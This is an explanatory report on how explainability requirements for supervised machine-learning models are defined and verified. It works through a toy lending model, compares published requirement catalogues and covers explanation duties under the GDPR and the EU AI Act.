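# Explainability requirements for supervised machine learning and how they are implemented and verified

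## What is an explainability requirement for a supervised model?

An explainability requirement is a stated condition that an explanation of a model's prediction, or the system that produces the explanation, must meet to be accepted. A bank might require every refusal letter to name the facts behind the refusal. A hospital might require that doctors can tell from an explanation when to overrule a suggested diagnosis. Researchers, lawmakers and standards bodies have published many such requirements, often in long catalogues, and the ways to check them vary widely.

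A supervised model is a function that a learning program fits to examples with known answers. The function maps the features of an example, such as income or blood pressure, to an answer. The task is called classification if the answer is a label ("repaid", "defaulted") and regression if it is a number. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe the fitting as an optimization problem in which the program picks, from a family of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average error on the training examples. The average error does not measure whether people can follow the chosen function. They usually cannot follow large neural networks or ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, which are called black boxes for this reason.

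Many automated systems run without explanations, and people accept this. Burkart and Huber give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, a problem that engineers understand well and can describe precisely, so a system only has to avoid collisions well enough. They contrast it with a tool that rates criminal risk, which should also conform to human notions of fairness that are hard to formalize. People want to see the reasons for a rating because accuracy alone is not enough. Lending raises the same difficulty.

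### A loan model and five ways to explain it

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans, and it learns to approve applicants if their income is stable AND (their debt is low OR their credit history is long). These three yes-or-no features give eight possible applicant profiles, and the model approves three of them. One applicant has a stable income, low debt and a short history, and is approved. A real lending model would have dozens of features and no simple rule like this, but this example is small enough for a reader to check every explanation by hand.

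This rule is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough to serve as its own explanation. As a decision tree, it checks income first, then debt, then history, and the applicant's path ends at the second step. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Burkart and Huber call this kind of interpretability *ante-hoc* because the model has it from the start. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. All four methods below are post-hoc and can work by feeding inputs to the model and observing its outputs.

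*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complicated one only near a single case. The method generates variations of the case, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to the closer variations and fits a short linear formula to the results. For the loan applicant, suppose we use all eight profiles and halve a profile's weight for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The best-fitting formula then starts at −0.37 and adds 0.78 for a stable income, 0.44 for low debt and 0.22 for a long history. It gives the applicant 0.85, while the model itself returns 1 for "approve". The two values differ because a linear formula can't exactly reproduce the model's combination of an AND and an OR.

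A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output over a reference population, then divides that difference among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. If all eight profiles are equally common, the average is 0.375. Stable income then receives +0.42, low debt +0.29 and the short history −0.08. Apart from rounding, these scores add up to the difference between the average and the output of 1.

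Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. A *counterfactual explanation* describes such a change, ideally the smallest one that leads to another outcome while everything else stays the same. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to receive counterfactuals for favourable decisions too. An approved applicant would learn that the lender would have refused the loan if their debt had been high or their income unstable. These two changes are equally small, and the paper notes that giving several counterfactuals is often more informative than giving only the closest one.

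The last type is a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an *anchor* as a set of conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. For the applicant, the anchor is "stable income and low debt". "Stable income" alone is not enough, because the model approves only three of the four profiles that have it, and the paper's threshold is 95%. The paper also explains a model of 400 decision trees trained on data from the Lending Club website. For that model, a credit score of 649 or below was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan", but for one applicant with a middling score, the rule also had to include the loan amount.

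All five explanations describe the model accurately, but they treat the short credit history differently. The tree never tests it, and the anchor and the counterfactual leave it out. LIME's formula would have added 0.22 for a long history but adds nothing for a short one. SHAP subtracts 0.08 for the short history, although the model would have approved the loan with either history. This happens because SHAP averages over the orders in which the features could become known, and in the orders where history comes before debt, a short history lowers the expected outcome. A requirement that an explanation list "the factors behind the decision" would therefore be open to dispute even for a model with three features.

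Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one prediction and nearby inputs, while a *global* one covers the whole model. The four post-hoc explanations above are local, and the rule itself is global. A surrogate can also be global. Burkart and Huber describe training a decision tree on a black box's predictions for the entire training set. Reading a local explanation as global leads to mistakes. For example, credit history makes no difference for applicants with low debt but decides the outcome for those with a stable income and high debt. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem in text, where a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews treated "not" as favourable in "not bad" and unfavourable in "not good".

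### Interpretability and explainability

Authors define *interpretability* and *explainability* differently. According to Burkart and Huber, interpretability usually means comprehending how a model works as a whole, while explainability applies when the model is incomprehensible and something else has to supply the explanation. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, instead say that interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model.

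Papers differ on whether SHAP scores for a black-box lending model fall under explainability or interpretability. They count as explainability in Burkart and Huber's usage, but Vonderhaar and colleagues list SHAP as an interpretability method, along with LIME, counterfactuals and anchors. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in understandable terms, and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a human understand it. It is hard to think of an explanation that would clearly meet one of these definitions and not the other.

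The first two sources do not apply their own distinctions consistently either. Burkart and Huber use "post-hoc interpretability" to mean surrogates for black boxes. Vonderhaar and colleagues want interpretability to let people simulate a model's behaviour, which is surely a form of insight into the model. They report that confusion in the literature caused difficulties early in their work.

The distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable" matters because contracts use these words. "The model shall be interpretable" could require a supplier to deliver a short decision tree, or only to attach SHAP scores to a neural network. From here on, *interpretable* describes only a model simple enough to be its own explanation. *Explainability* covers both such models and post-hoc explanations, and a condition on either counts as an explainability requirement even if its author wrote "interpretability".

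### Requirements, verification and validation

Engineers conventionally write a requirement as a sentence with "shall". A *functional requirement* concerns what a system does: the inputs it takes, the outputs it returns and the processing in between. A *non-functional requirement* concerns a quality such as security or speed, or a limit on how engineers may build the system. Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, found no consensus on what a non-functional requirement is and defined it as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system".

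Most writers on the subject class explainability as a non-functional requirement. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) does so and adds that a system is explainable only with respect to certain aspects and certain groups. Burkart and Huber's list of audiences shows why the group matters. An applicant without technical knowledge wants to learn why the lender refused a loan and needs a very simple explanation, whereas the developer who trained the model wants to debug it and can use its internals. According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a requirement must therefore state who needs the explanation and in which context, its form and level of detail, and the criteria for accepting it.

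Whether a requirement counts as functional can depend on its wording. Glinz gives the example of a requirement that a system prevent unauthorized access to customer data, which is non-functional on all the usual definitions. If it is reworded to require that the database admit only users with an authorized name and password, it becomes functional, though the concern is still security. Similarly, "The loan system shall be explainable" states a quality, but it can be reworded as a function that a programmer can start work on: "With every refusal, the system shall output a smallest change to the application that would have led to approval."

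The wording of a requirement also determines how it can be checked. In Glinz's scheme, a requirement with a number in it is checked by measurement, and one that specifies operations can be checked by review, testing or formal proof. He sees no direct way to check a purely qualitative requirement, such as "explanations shall be clear", which leaves stakeholders' judgement, a prototype or a measurable substitute.

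*Verification* checks that a product meets its written requirements, while *validation* checks that a product meeting those requirements gives people what they need. NASA's systems engineering handbook associates verification with the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation with "Was the right end product realized?" For example, a lender might refuse an applicant who has a stable income, high debt and a short credit history, and explain in a letter that a long history would have led to approval. The letter passes verification because it names a smallest change, as the functional requirement above demands. But the applicant cannot acquire a long history by next month. Paying down the debt would have worked just as well and might be feasible, but only a check on what applicants need would reveal that the letter left this option out.

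### Four kinds of evidence

NASA accepts four methods for both tasks: analysis, test, inspection and demonstration. For explanations, these correspond roughly to a proof, a measurement against a threshold, a written record and a result obtained with people. An explainability requirement can specify any of these, and the loan model can illustrate each.

*Whenever the lender gives stable income and low debt as the reasons for an approval, no credit history shall change the decision.* Verifying this requirement takes a proof. For the loan model, the proof checks two cases, a short history and a long one. With thirty yes-or-no features, fixing two leaves 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million, so a practical proof has to use the structure of the model. Anchors do not meet this requirement in general, although the loan model's anchor does. The anchor algorithm uses samples to establish, with a chosen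 probability, that a rule reaches a chosen precision. At 95% precision, up to one in twenty of the cases that fit the rule may get a different prediction. A smallest set of feature values that fixes the prediction without exception is called a *sufficient reason*.

Fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, can be measured. The lender might write: *a surrogate shall return the same decision as the model for at least 95% of applications*. A crude surrogate that approves everyone with a stable income agrees with the model on seven of the eight profiles, or 87.5%, so it fails if the profiles are equally common. It is wrong only about applicants with a stable income, high debt and a short history. If these make up 3% of the lender's real applicants, the same surrogate scores 97% and passes, although it does not use debt and is wrong about everyone refused for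 high debt and a short history. The requirement therefore needs to specify the sample of applications to test on as well as the threshold.

A requirement to keep a written record is the easiest to verify. *For every decision, the lender shall store the version of the model, the applicant's data and the explanation sent.* An auditor can check this by inspecting the files, much as NASA's definition of inspection covers drawings, documents and other records. The files form part of a model's *provenance*, the record of the data, processing steps, code and settings that produced a model or an explanation. Vonderhaar and colleagues go further and treat saving the right provenance as verification of interpretability itself. But a complete file shows only what the lender sent, and the explanation in it can be false. Checking whether the stated reasons were the model's reasons still requires proof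 or measurement.

The last kind of evidence comes from testing people, as in this requirement: *of 100 applicants who have read their explanation, at least 80 shall predict correctly whether the lender would have approved them with high debt*. Ribeiro and colleagues use a stricter score in their work on anchors. They count only the cases in which a person feels confident about what the model will do, and measure the share of those predictions that are correct, because people who are confident but often wrong probably don't understand the model. Such a test is still verification, because the requirement specifies the condition and its threshold. NASA's handbook has a comparable case, in which a pilot sits in a cockpit mock-up to show that every control is within reach. Finding out whether applicants who can predict the model also make better decisions about their debts is validation and needs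 a different study.

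## What do the published catalogues ask for, and what evidence do they accept?

Some published catalogues of explainability requirements describe a method such as SHAP, while others describe a single explanation, a whole software system or the goals of the people around it. The catalogues also use the same few terms in different senses, so a term that a lender copies into a contract may require different tests depending on the catalogue.

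### The Explainability Fact Sheets

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes that every explanation method should come with a standard fact sheet of 36 items. Developers can fill it in while they design a method, and users can read it to compare methods.

The two computer scientists compiled the items from research on explainable AI. They read papers that introduce explanation methods, to find out which criteria had guided the design and the tests, and papers from computer science and the social sciences that propose criteria directly. They write that they only grouped similar ideas that had appeared under different names, and that the list is not final. The list is a good record of what researchers have cared about, but they did not test whether the people who receive explanations care about the same things.

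| Dimension | Items |
|---|---|
| Functional | F1 problem supervision level, F2 problem type, F3 explanation target, F4 explanation breadth or scope, F5 computational complexity, F6 applicable model class, F7 relation to the predictive system, F8 compatible feature types, F9 caveats and assumptions |
| Operational | O1 explanation family, O2 explanatory medium, O3 system interaction, O4 explanation domain, O5 data and model transparency, O6 explanation audience, O7 function of the explanation, O8 causality vs. actionability, O9 trust vs. performance, O10 provenance |
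| Usability | U1 soundness, U2 completeness, U3 contextfullness, U4 interactiveness, U5 actionability, U6 chronology, U7 coherence, U8 novelty, U9 complexity, U10 personalisation, U11 parsimony |
| Safety | S1 information leakage, S2 explanation misuse, S3 explanation invariance, S4 explanation quality |
| Validation | V1 user studies, V2 synthetic experiments |

An engineer can use the functional items to check whether a method suits a task. A lender whose data include categories such as type of employment can rule out a method that accepts only numbers (F8). Sokol and Flach's scope item (F4) adds *cohort* explanations, which cover a subgroup of the data, between local and global ones. The caveats (F9) include assumptions such as independence between features, which is unlikely to hold for income and debt.

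The operational items concern deployment. The explanation family (O1) can be an association (such as a feature attribution), a contrast (such as a counterfactual) or a causal mechanism. Most explanations are not causal, and Sokol and Flach want developers to tell users so (O8). A counterfactual can show an applicant that low debt would have changed the lender's decision, but it doesn't show that debt makes people default. Provenance (O10) specifies whether each explanation is based on the model, the data or both. If possible, the method should also identify the training examples that influenced the prediction.

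The usability items describe the explanation from the recipient's point of view. *Soundness* is how faithful the explanation is to the model. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring it by comparing the model's outputs with those of the explanation, and they exempt interpretable models because the same algorithm produces both the prediction and the explanation. *Completeness* is how far an explanation holds beyond the case that prompted it. One measure is the share of all cases to which it applies. The loan model's anchor, "stable income and low debt", applies to two of the eight applicant profiles, so its completeness is 25%. *Contextfullness* means stating the conditions under which an explanation holds, so that nobody applies a local explanation too broadly.

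Many of the other usability items come from research on how people explain things to each other. Applicants prefer an explanation they can act on, such as one about their number of active loans rather than their age (U5). They also prefer recent causes (U6). If someone has three loans and paying back any one would lead to approval, the most recent loan seems the most natural reason for the refusal. Other items are coherence, which means agreement with what the recipient already believes, and novelty, which means pointing to something surprising. Both depend on personalisation, because a system can't predict what will surprise someone without a model of what that person knows. Sokol and Flach consider personalisation the hardest item to satisfy.

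S3, one of the safety items, requires explanations to be stable and consistent. A method is *stable* if it gives the same explanation every time it runs on the same input. It is *consistent* if similar cases receive similar explanations, and if one case receives comparable explanations from different models trained on the same data. Sokol and Flach justify the last condition on the grounds that an explanation should ideally reflect the phenomenon behind the data rather than a quirk of one model. This is hard to reconcile with soundness, because two models can reject the same applicant for different reasons, and sound explanations of them should then differ. S4 concerns doubtful predictions. The recipient should be told that a counterfactual deserves little trust if it lies where the training data are sparse.

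The validation items record how the developers tested the method, with or without people. Like the functional and operational items, they describe the method, whereas the usability items mostly describe the explanations it produces.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, focused more narrowly on the quality of the explanation itself. They drew twelve properties from the conceptual literature, tried to limit their overlap, and used them to sort the tests in 361 papers. They call the list Co-12 because each property's name begins with "Co".

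- Correctness: the explanation is true to the model.
- Completeness: it covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible.
- Consistency: identical inputs receive identical explanations.
- Continuity: similar inputs receive similar explanations.
- Contrastivity: it shows why this outcome occurred and not another.
- Covariate complexity: its features, and the interactions between them, are simple enough for people to understand.
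- Compactness: it is short.
- Composition: its format and organisation make it clear.
- Confidence: it includes a measure of how certain the prediction or the explanation is.
- Context: it suits the user's needs and expertise.
- Coherence: it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs.
- Controllability: the user can interact with it or correct it.

The first six properties concern the content of an explanation, the next three concern its presentation, and the last three concern its user. Consistency and continuity are properties of the explanation method, since judging either requires more than one explanation.

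Completeness has two forms. An explanation is *reasoning-complete* to the extent that it describes the model's internal workings, and *output-complete* to the extent that it accounts for the model's outputs. The loan model's printed rule is complete in both respects. A surrogate that reproduces a neural network's every decision is output-complete, but it may reach those decisions by an unrelated process.

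Nauta and colleagues omit running time because it does not affect the quality of an explanation, and they place privacy, fairness and safety outside their scope, although a buyer would care about all of these. With this narrower scope, they can match every property they include with at least one automated test.

### Applications, stakeholders and systems

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) use three dimensions to match an application's explanation needs to the learning techniques that can meet them. *Source* is where the explanatory information comes from. It ranges along a continuum from *introspective* explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, to *post-hoc rationalisations*, which come from another process that only observed it. *Depth* is whether an explanation covers only how the model used the features or also how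 the model arose from its training data. *Scope* is whether an explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches people what the system will do in other cases.

Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heat map of the image would show which pixels mattered, but the people in charge would also want to know what in the training data led to the error, because that may reveal where the robot will repeat it. They find that researchers have largely neglected this deeper kind of explanation, as well as explanations meant for teaching.

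The demands vary with the application. For a service robot that surprises its user, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible rationalisation is enough and may even be better than the truth. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they call for introspective explanations that also cover the training data. They leave metrics to future work, so their dimensions help to specify an explanation but not to check one.

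They also give a reason to doubt Sokol and Flach's exemption for interpretable models. Suppose the correct boundary between two classes is a diagonal line. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate the line with a staircase of small rules. The tree is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, but these rules can be as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

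In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) extracted 29 stakeholder goals from more than 100 publications and assigned them to five classes of people: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In lending, these could be the loan officer, the programmer, the applicant, the bank's management and the supervisory authority. Affected parties want fairness, deployers want people to accept the system, and developers want to check that it works as intended. Most of the publications claim that explanations serve these goals without testing it, and Langer and colleagues based some of the assignments on their own common sense.

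Langer and colleagues' most useful idea for verification is that a goal can be satisfied in two ways. The goal of fairness is *substantially* satisfied if the system is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if the stakeholder can assess how fair it is. Explanations contribute mainly to epistemic satisfaction. A good explanation of an unfair lending model lets a regulator see the unfairness, but the model stays unfair until someone changes it. Explanations alone therefore can't meet a requirement such as "explanations shall ensure fairness". Langer and colleagues add that explanations bring any such benefit by way of the stakeholder's understanding, which researchers can examine by asking people to predict what the model will do.

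*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) also defines explainability in terms of understanding, but it covers whole systems, including software without machine learning. Its definition builds on *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*. A system is explainable with respect to a given aspect, addressee and context if an explainer can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the intended addressee. For example, doctors may understand a diagnostic system but have to translate its output for patients. That system is explainable if the doctors are the intended addressees, but not if the patients are, because the paper focuses on systems that explain themselves directly to the end user.

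The catalogue by Chazette and colleagues lists 57 qualities of a system that explanations may improve or harm, from usability and safety to development cost. They gathered the qualities from 229 papers and discussed them in two workshops, one with philosophers and psychologists and one with software engineers. Some qualities are marked as both improved and harmed. For example, explanations can help users decide more accurately, but can also lead them to agree with wrong suggestions. The marks record effects that researchers have reported or that experts consider plausible. They warn of effects to investigate during design, but a lender could not infer from them how large any effect would be.

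### One demand under several names

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, compared several earlier lists and found substantial overlap in their core demands but gaps outside that core. It reduced the demands to seven that suit tests without human participants. The following table matches the names used across the catalogues, and its last column gives the kind of evidence needed for each demand.

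| Demand | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues | Other lists | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Soundness | Correctness | Sheh and Monteath: introspective source | Measurement, sometimes proof |
| Accounts for much of the model's behaviour | Completeness | Completeness | Chazette and colleagues: completeness, as a metric | Measurement, sometimes proof |
| Same input, same explanation | Invariance ("stable") | Consistency | None | Measurement, or proof for a method without randomness |
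| Similar inputs, similar explanations | Invariance ("consistent") | Continuity | None | Measurement |
| Short | Parsimony | Compactness | *Unifying VXAI*: parsimony | Measurement |
| Contrasts the outcome with another | Explanation family, as one option | Contrastivity | None | Measurement |
| States its uncertainty | Explanation quality | Confidence | None | Record, then measurement |
| States when it holds | Contextfullness | None | None | Record, sometimes proof |
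| Traces the decision to training data | Provenance | None | Sheh and Monteath: model depth | Record |
| Protects data and model | Information leakage, misuse | Out of scope | Chazette and colleagues: privacy, security, model confidentiality | Record, then measurement |
| Uses features people understand | Explanation domain, transparency | Covariate complexity | None | Test with people |
| Agrees with the user's beliefs | Coherence | Coherence | *Unifying VXAI*: plausibility | Test with people |
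| Suits the user's needs | Audience, personalisation | Context | Chazette and colleagues: addressee and context | Test with people |
| Prefers recent causes | Chronology | None | None | Record |
| Points to something surprising | Novelty | None | None | Test with people |
| Enables informed consent | None | None | Langer and colleagues only | Test with people |
| Keeps customers loyal | None | None | Chazette and colleagues only | Test with people |

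The catalogues use some of the same words for different properties. "Consistent" in the Fact Sheets mostly corresponds to "continuity" in Co-12, while "consistency" in Co-12 mostly corresponds to "stable" in the Fact Sheets. A supplier could satisfy a clause about consistency in the Co-12 sense by fixing the seed of a random number generator. In the Fact Sheets sense, the supplier would have to show that two nearly identical applicants receive nearly identical reasons. "Controllability" in Co-12 means that a user can influence an explanation, but Langer and colleagues use it for human control over the whole system. They also use "confidence" for something the user feels, whereas in Co-12 it is a figure in the explanation.

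The most confusing term in the catalogues is "fidelity". Sokol and Flach use it as a collective name for soundness and completeness. Nauta and colleagues use it for a test of how often a model and its explanation give the same output, which they classify under completeness. Sokol and Flach recommend the same comparison as a measure of soundness. A lender whose surrogate agrees with its model on 97% of applications could therefore report that result as evidence of either property. Nauta and colleagues' classification is more convincing, because the crude surrogate that uses only income can score just as high. Agreement on outputs is therefore poor evidence that an explanation gives the model's reasons.

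### Discussion as evidence

None of the 36 items in the Fact Sheets requires a proof. The closest is computational complexity, for which developers may give either a mathematical bound on the running time or an average over 1,000 runs. Soundness, completeness, parsimony and invariance can be measured. Most functional and operational items require only an accurate description of the method. Coherence, novelty and suitability for the audience depend on who receives the explanation, and Sokol and Flach suggest user studies for some of these.

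Sokol and Flach divide the items in their fact sheets into two classes. A *quantitative* item is one that developers can measure or settle with a definite statement. For a *qualitative* item, developers can offer either a user study or a critical discussion, which Sokol and Flach describe as an informal argument. Developers fill in the sheets themselves, but anyone familiar with the method or its code can also write or correct one. Sokol and Flach propose collecting the sheets online, with something like peer review.

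A sheet should also state whether it describes an algorithm on paper, a program that implements it, or a mixture. In theory, counterfactual explanations can satisfy most of the list. They can be interactive, for example, because a user can ask what would have to change about one particular feature, but a program that always prints the same counterfactual doesn't allow this. Similarly, a guarantee proved for an algorithm covers the delivered software only if the code follows the algorithm.

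Sokol and Flach's list accepts discussion as evidence, which makes it doubtful that its items are requirements. An explanation must be able to fail a requirement, but many of the items have no failing answer. For example, a method may be ante-hoc or post-hoc, local or global. Sokol and Flach think that every method should aim to satisfy all the usability items, but a developer can complete even those entries by admitting that the method ignores them, as Sokol and Flach do for chronology in their own sheet for LIME. The list therefore requires only disclosure. An auditor can verify disclosure by inspecting the sheet, but a method that leaks training data would pass as long as its developer discussed the leak in the sheet.

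Sokol and Flach acknowledge that some properties on their fact sheets are subjective, hard to measure and without a single correct answer. They argue that this should not count against the sheets, because a discussion can still clarify properties that nobody can measure directly. If developers describe and justify how they validated a method, readers can judge whether it suits their own purpose. Sokol and Flach deliberately chose the name "fact sheet" over "standard" because they want users to be free to take as much or as little from the list as they like, and because enforced standards might slow research down. They leave standards to bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' association, and hope that their list can serve as a basis.

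This is a good defence of the sheets as a guide for choosing a method, but it is less convincing for certification, where it must be possible to fail. Yet Sokol and Flach also recommend the sheets for reporting to regulators and certification bodies, and Sokol's teaching slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, list compliance and certification among the uses of the same framework as a checklist. Sokol and Vogt (2024) concede in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that lists such as the Fact Sheets do not provide specific metrics. To turn an item into a verifiable requirement, a buyer has to add the acceptable answer. This is easy for compatible feature types (F8), where the requirement could be "the method shall accept categorical features". For soundness, the buyer also needs a metric, a threshold and a sample of cases, and the catalogue does not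 supply the last two.

### Requirements that conflict

Sokol and Flach acknowledge that many of the listed properties cannot be achieved together, so a buyer often cannot get all of them. They also acknowledge that the importance of each property depends on the application.

Even in the loan model, increasing coverage can reduce fidelity. The rule "stable income and low debt lead to approval" is always right but applies to only two of the eight profiles. Without the condition on debt, it applies to four profiles but is wrong about one of them. Sokol and Flach cite work by Kulesza and colleagues on music recommendations, which found that both properties matter but that completeness should take priority when they conflict. They also cite a warning that this depends on the domain. That seems right, since a listener who overgeneralises from an explanation hears a song they dislike, while an applicant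 may apply for a loan and be refused.

By Sokol and Flach's own definitions, simple counterfactuals should favour soundness over completeness, since explanations of a single data point generalise least. Yet Sokol and Flach write that simple counterfactuals favour completeness over soundness because they are specific to one data point.

Simplifying an explanation can reduce both its fidelity and its coverage. A surrogate for the loan model that uses only income matches seven of the eight decisions. Adding either debt or history doesn't improve the score, however the two features are combined. Only a surrogate with all three features matches all eight decisions, so a limit of two features would rule out a perfect explanation of even this tiny model. Nauta and colleagues want to balance completeness against compactness so that explanations don't overwhelm people. Some simplifications do no harm,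 however. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground map, which distorts distances and directions but is reliable for passengers because it correctly shows the stops and interchanges they need. A lender who wants to shorten an explanation would likewise have to know what the applicant will use it for.

An explanation that fits the user's beliefs can misrepresent the model. Suppose a loan officer is convinced that credit history always matters, but for an applicant with a stable income and low debt, the loan model gives the same answer whatever the history. The officer will find a correct explanation, which leaves credit history out, less sensible than a false one that mentions it. Sokol and Flach note that people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs, so users are more likely to accept coherent explanations, which fit what they already believe. Sokol and Flach want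 explanations to respect users' beliefs only when those beliefs are correct, and they recognise that novelty can conflict with coherence.

Nauta and colleagues insist on evaluating correctness and coherence separately. An explanation can look unreasonable because the explanation method is faulty, or because the model is faulty and the explanation accurately reflects this. Someone who only looks at the explanation can't tell which. Tests with users can therefore favour methods whose explanations match people's expectations over methods that reveal what the model does. Sheh and Monteath accept this for their service robot, but the same preference would be a serious defect in an audit. Sokol and Vogt consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one merely a wasted effort. They propose testing the content of explanations with algorithms and their presentation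 with people, so that a good result on one test can't hide a bad result on the other.

The last conflict is between openness and the protection of data and models. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a case by its most similar training examples, so explanations of it can reveal those examples, which in lending are records of real customers. Counterfactuals for a rule-based model can reveal its exact thresholds. Chazette and colleagues point out that openness can also help privacy, because an explanation may show developers that a feature correlates with sensitive information, and they can then remove that feature.

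In the loan model, a single letter can reveal the entire rule to anyone who assumes that the model never counts an advantage against an applicant. For an applicant with an unstable income, high debt and a short history, the letter would list every smallest change that would have led to approval: a stable income with low debt, or a stable income with a long history. Reconstructing a larger model would take more letters, and Sokol and Flach want developers to consider how many explanations someone would need to copy or game a model. Langer and colleagues describe a similar problem in recruitment, where explaining a low score on a selection test may let later candidates game the test and make it useless.

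Sokol and Flach suggest several ways to limit what an outsider can learn from an explanation, including shortening it, explaining aggregated data and using vague thresholds such as "slightly more". These protections also make the explanation less useful to the person who receives it. If the lender in Wachter and colleagues' example had written "a higher income" instead of £45,000, the applicant would not know whether to ask for a raise or look for a different lender.

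## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

If a lender in the European Union wants to withhold part of an explanation from an applicant to keep its model secret, a court or a data protection authority decides whether it may. Other laws require lenders to give reasons for a refusal or require suppliers to keep documentation on a model, and regulators and standards bodies have added guidance. Most of these texts require a record, or an account that a particular person can understand. None requires a proof about an explanation or sets a minimum fidelity score.

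### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It allows them only where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. For contract and consent, the organisation must at least offer a human reviewer, hear the person's view and let them contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

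The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information the agency sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

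The Austrian court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have had to list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data the process used. The organisation must provide this explanation even if the model is complicated. The Court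 added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

If the lender using the loan model refused an applicant with a stable income, high debt and a short credit history, LIME's weighted formula alone would probably not be an adequate explanation. A better letter would say that the model used income, debt and credit history, and that either low debt or a long history would have led to approval. The Court's words about the extent of a change also suggest that a lender should give amounts where the model uses them. A letter that mentions only "a higher income" might therefore be inadequate, although Sokol and Flach recommend such vague thresholds to protect models from copying.

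The words "actually applied" amount to a fidelity requirement, since an invented reason does not describe what the process did. The Austrian court had asked whether people must receive enough information to check for themselves that an explanation matches the process, but the Court of Justice did not include that condition in its answer. Checking therefore falls largely to the data protection authorities, which can use Article 58 to demand the information they need from an organisation.

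Under the ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The Court found that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its own explanation duties for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A *provider* develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while one that builds its own is usually both.

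| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and independent assessors | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Record, including measurements of the provider's choice |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use | Record, and in principle a test with people |
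| Article 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly | In principle a test with people |
| Article 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision adversely affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Understandable account |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", but it does not require an interpretable model. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose model has no explanation tool could argue that this item does not apply, though it would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output.

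Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system to interpret its output correctly and to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For example, a loan officer would misinterpret the output by taking a SHAP score of −0.08 for a short credit history as proof that a long history would have helped. A provider could test loan officers to find out how common this mistake is, but the Act doesn't specify such a test or a required pass rate.

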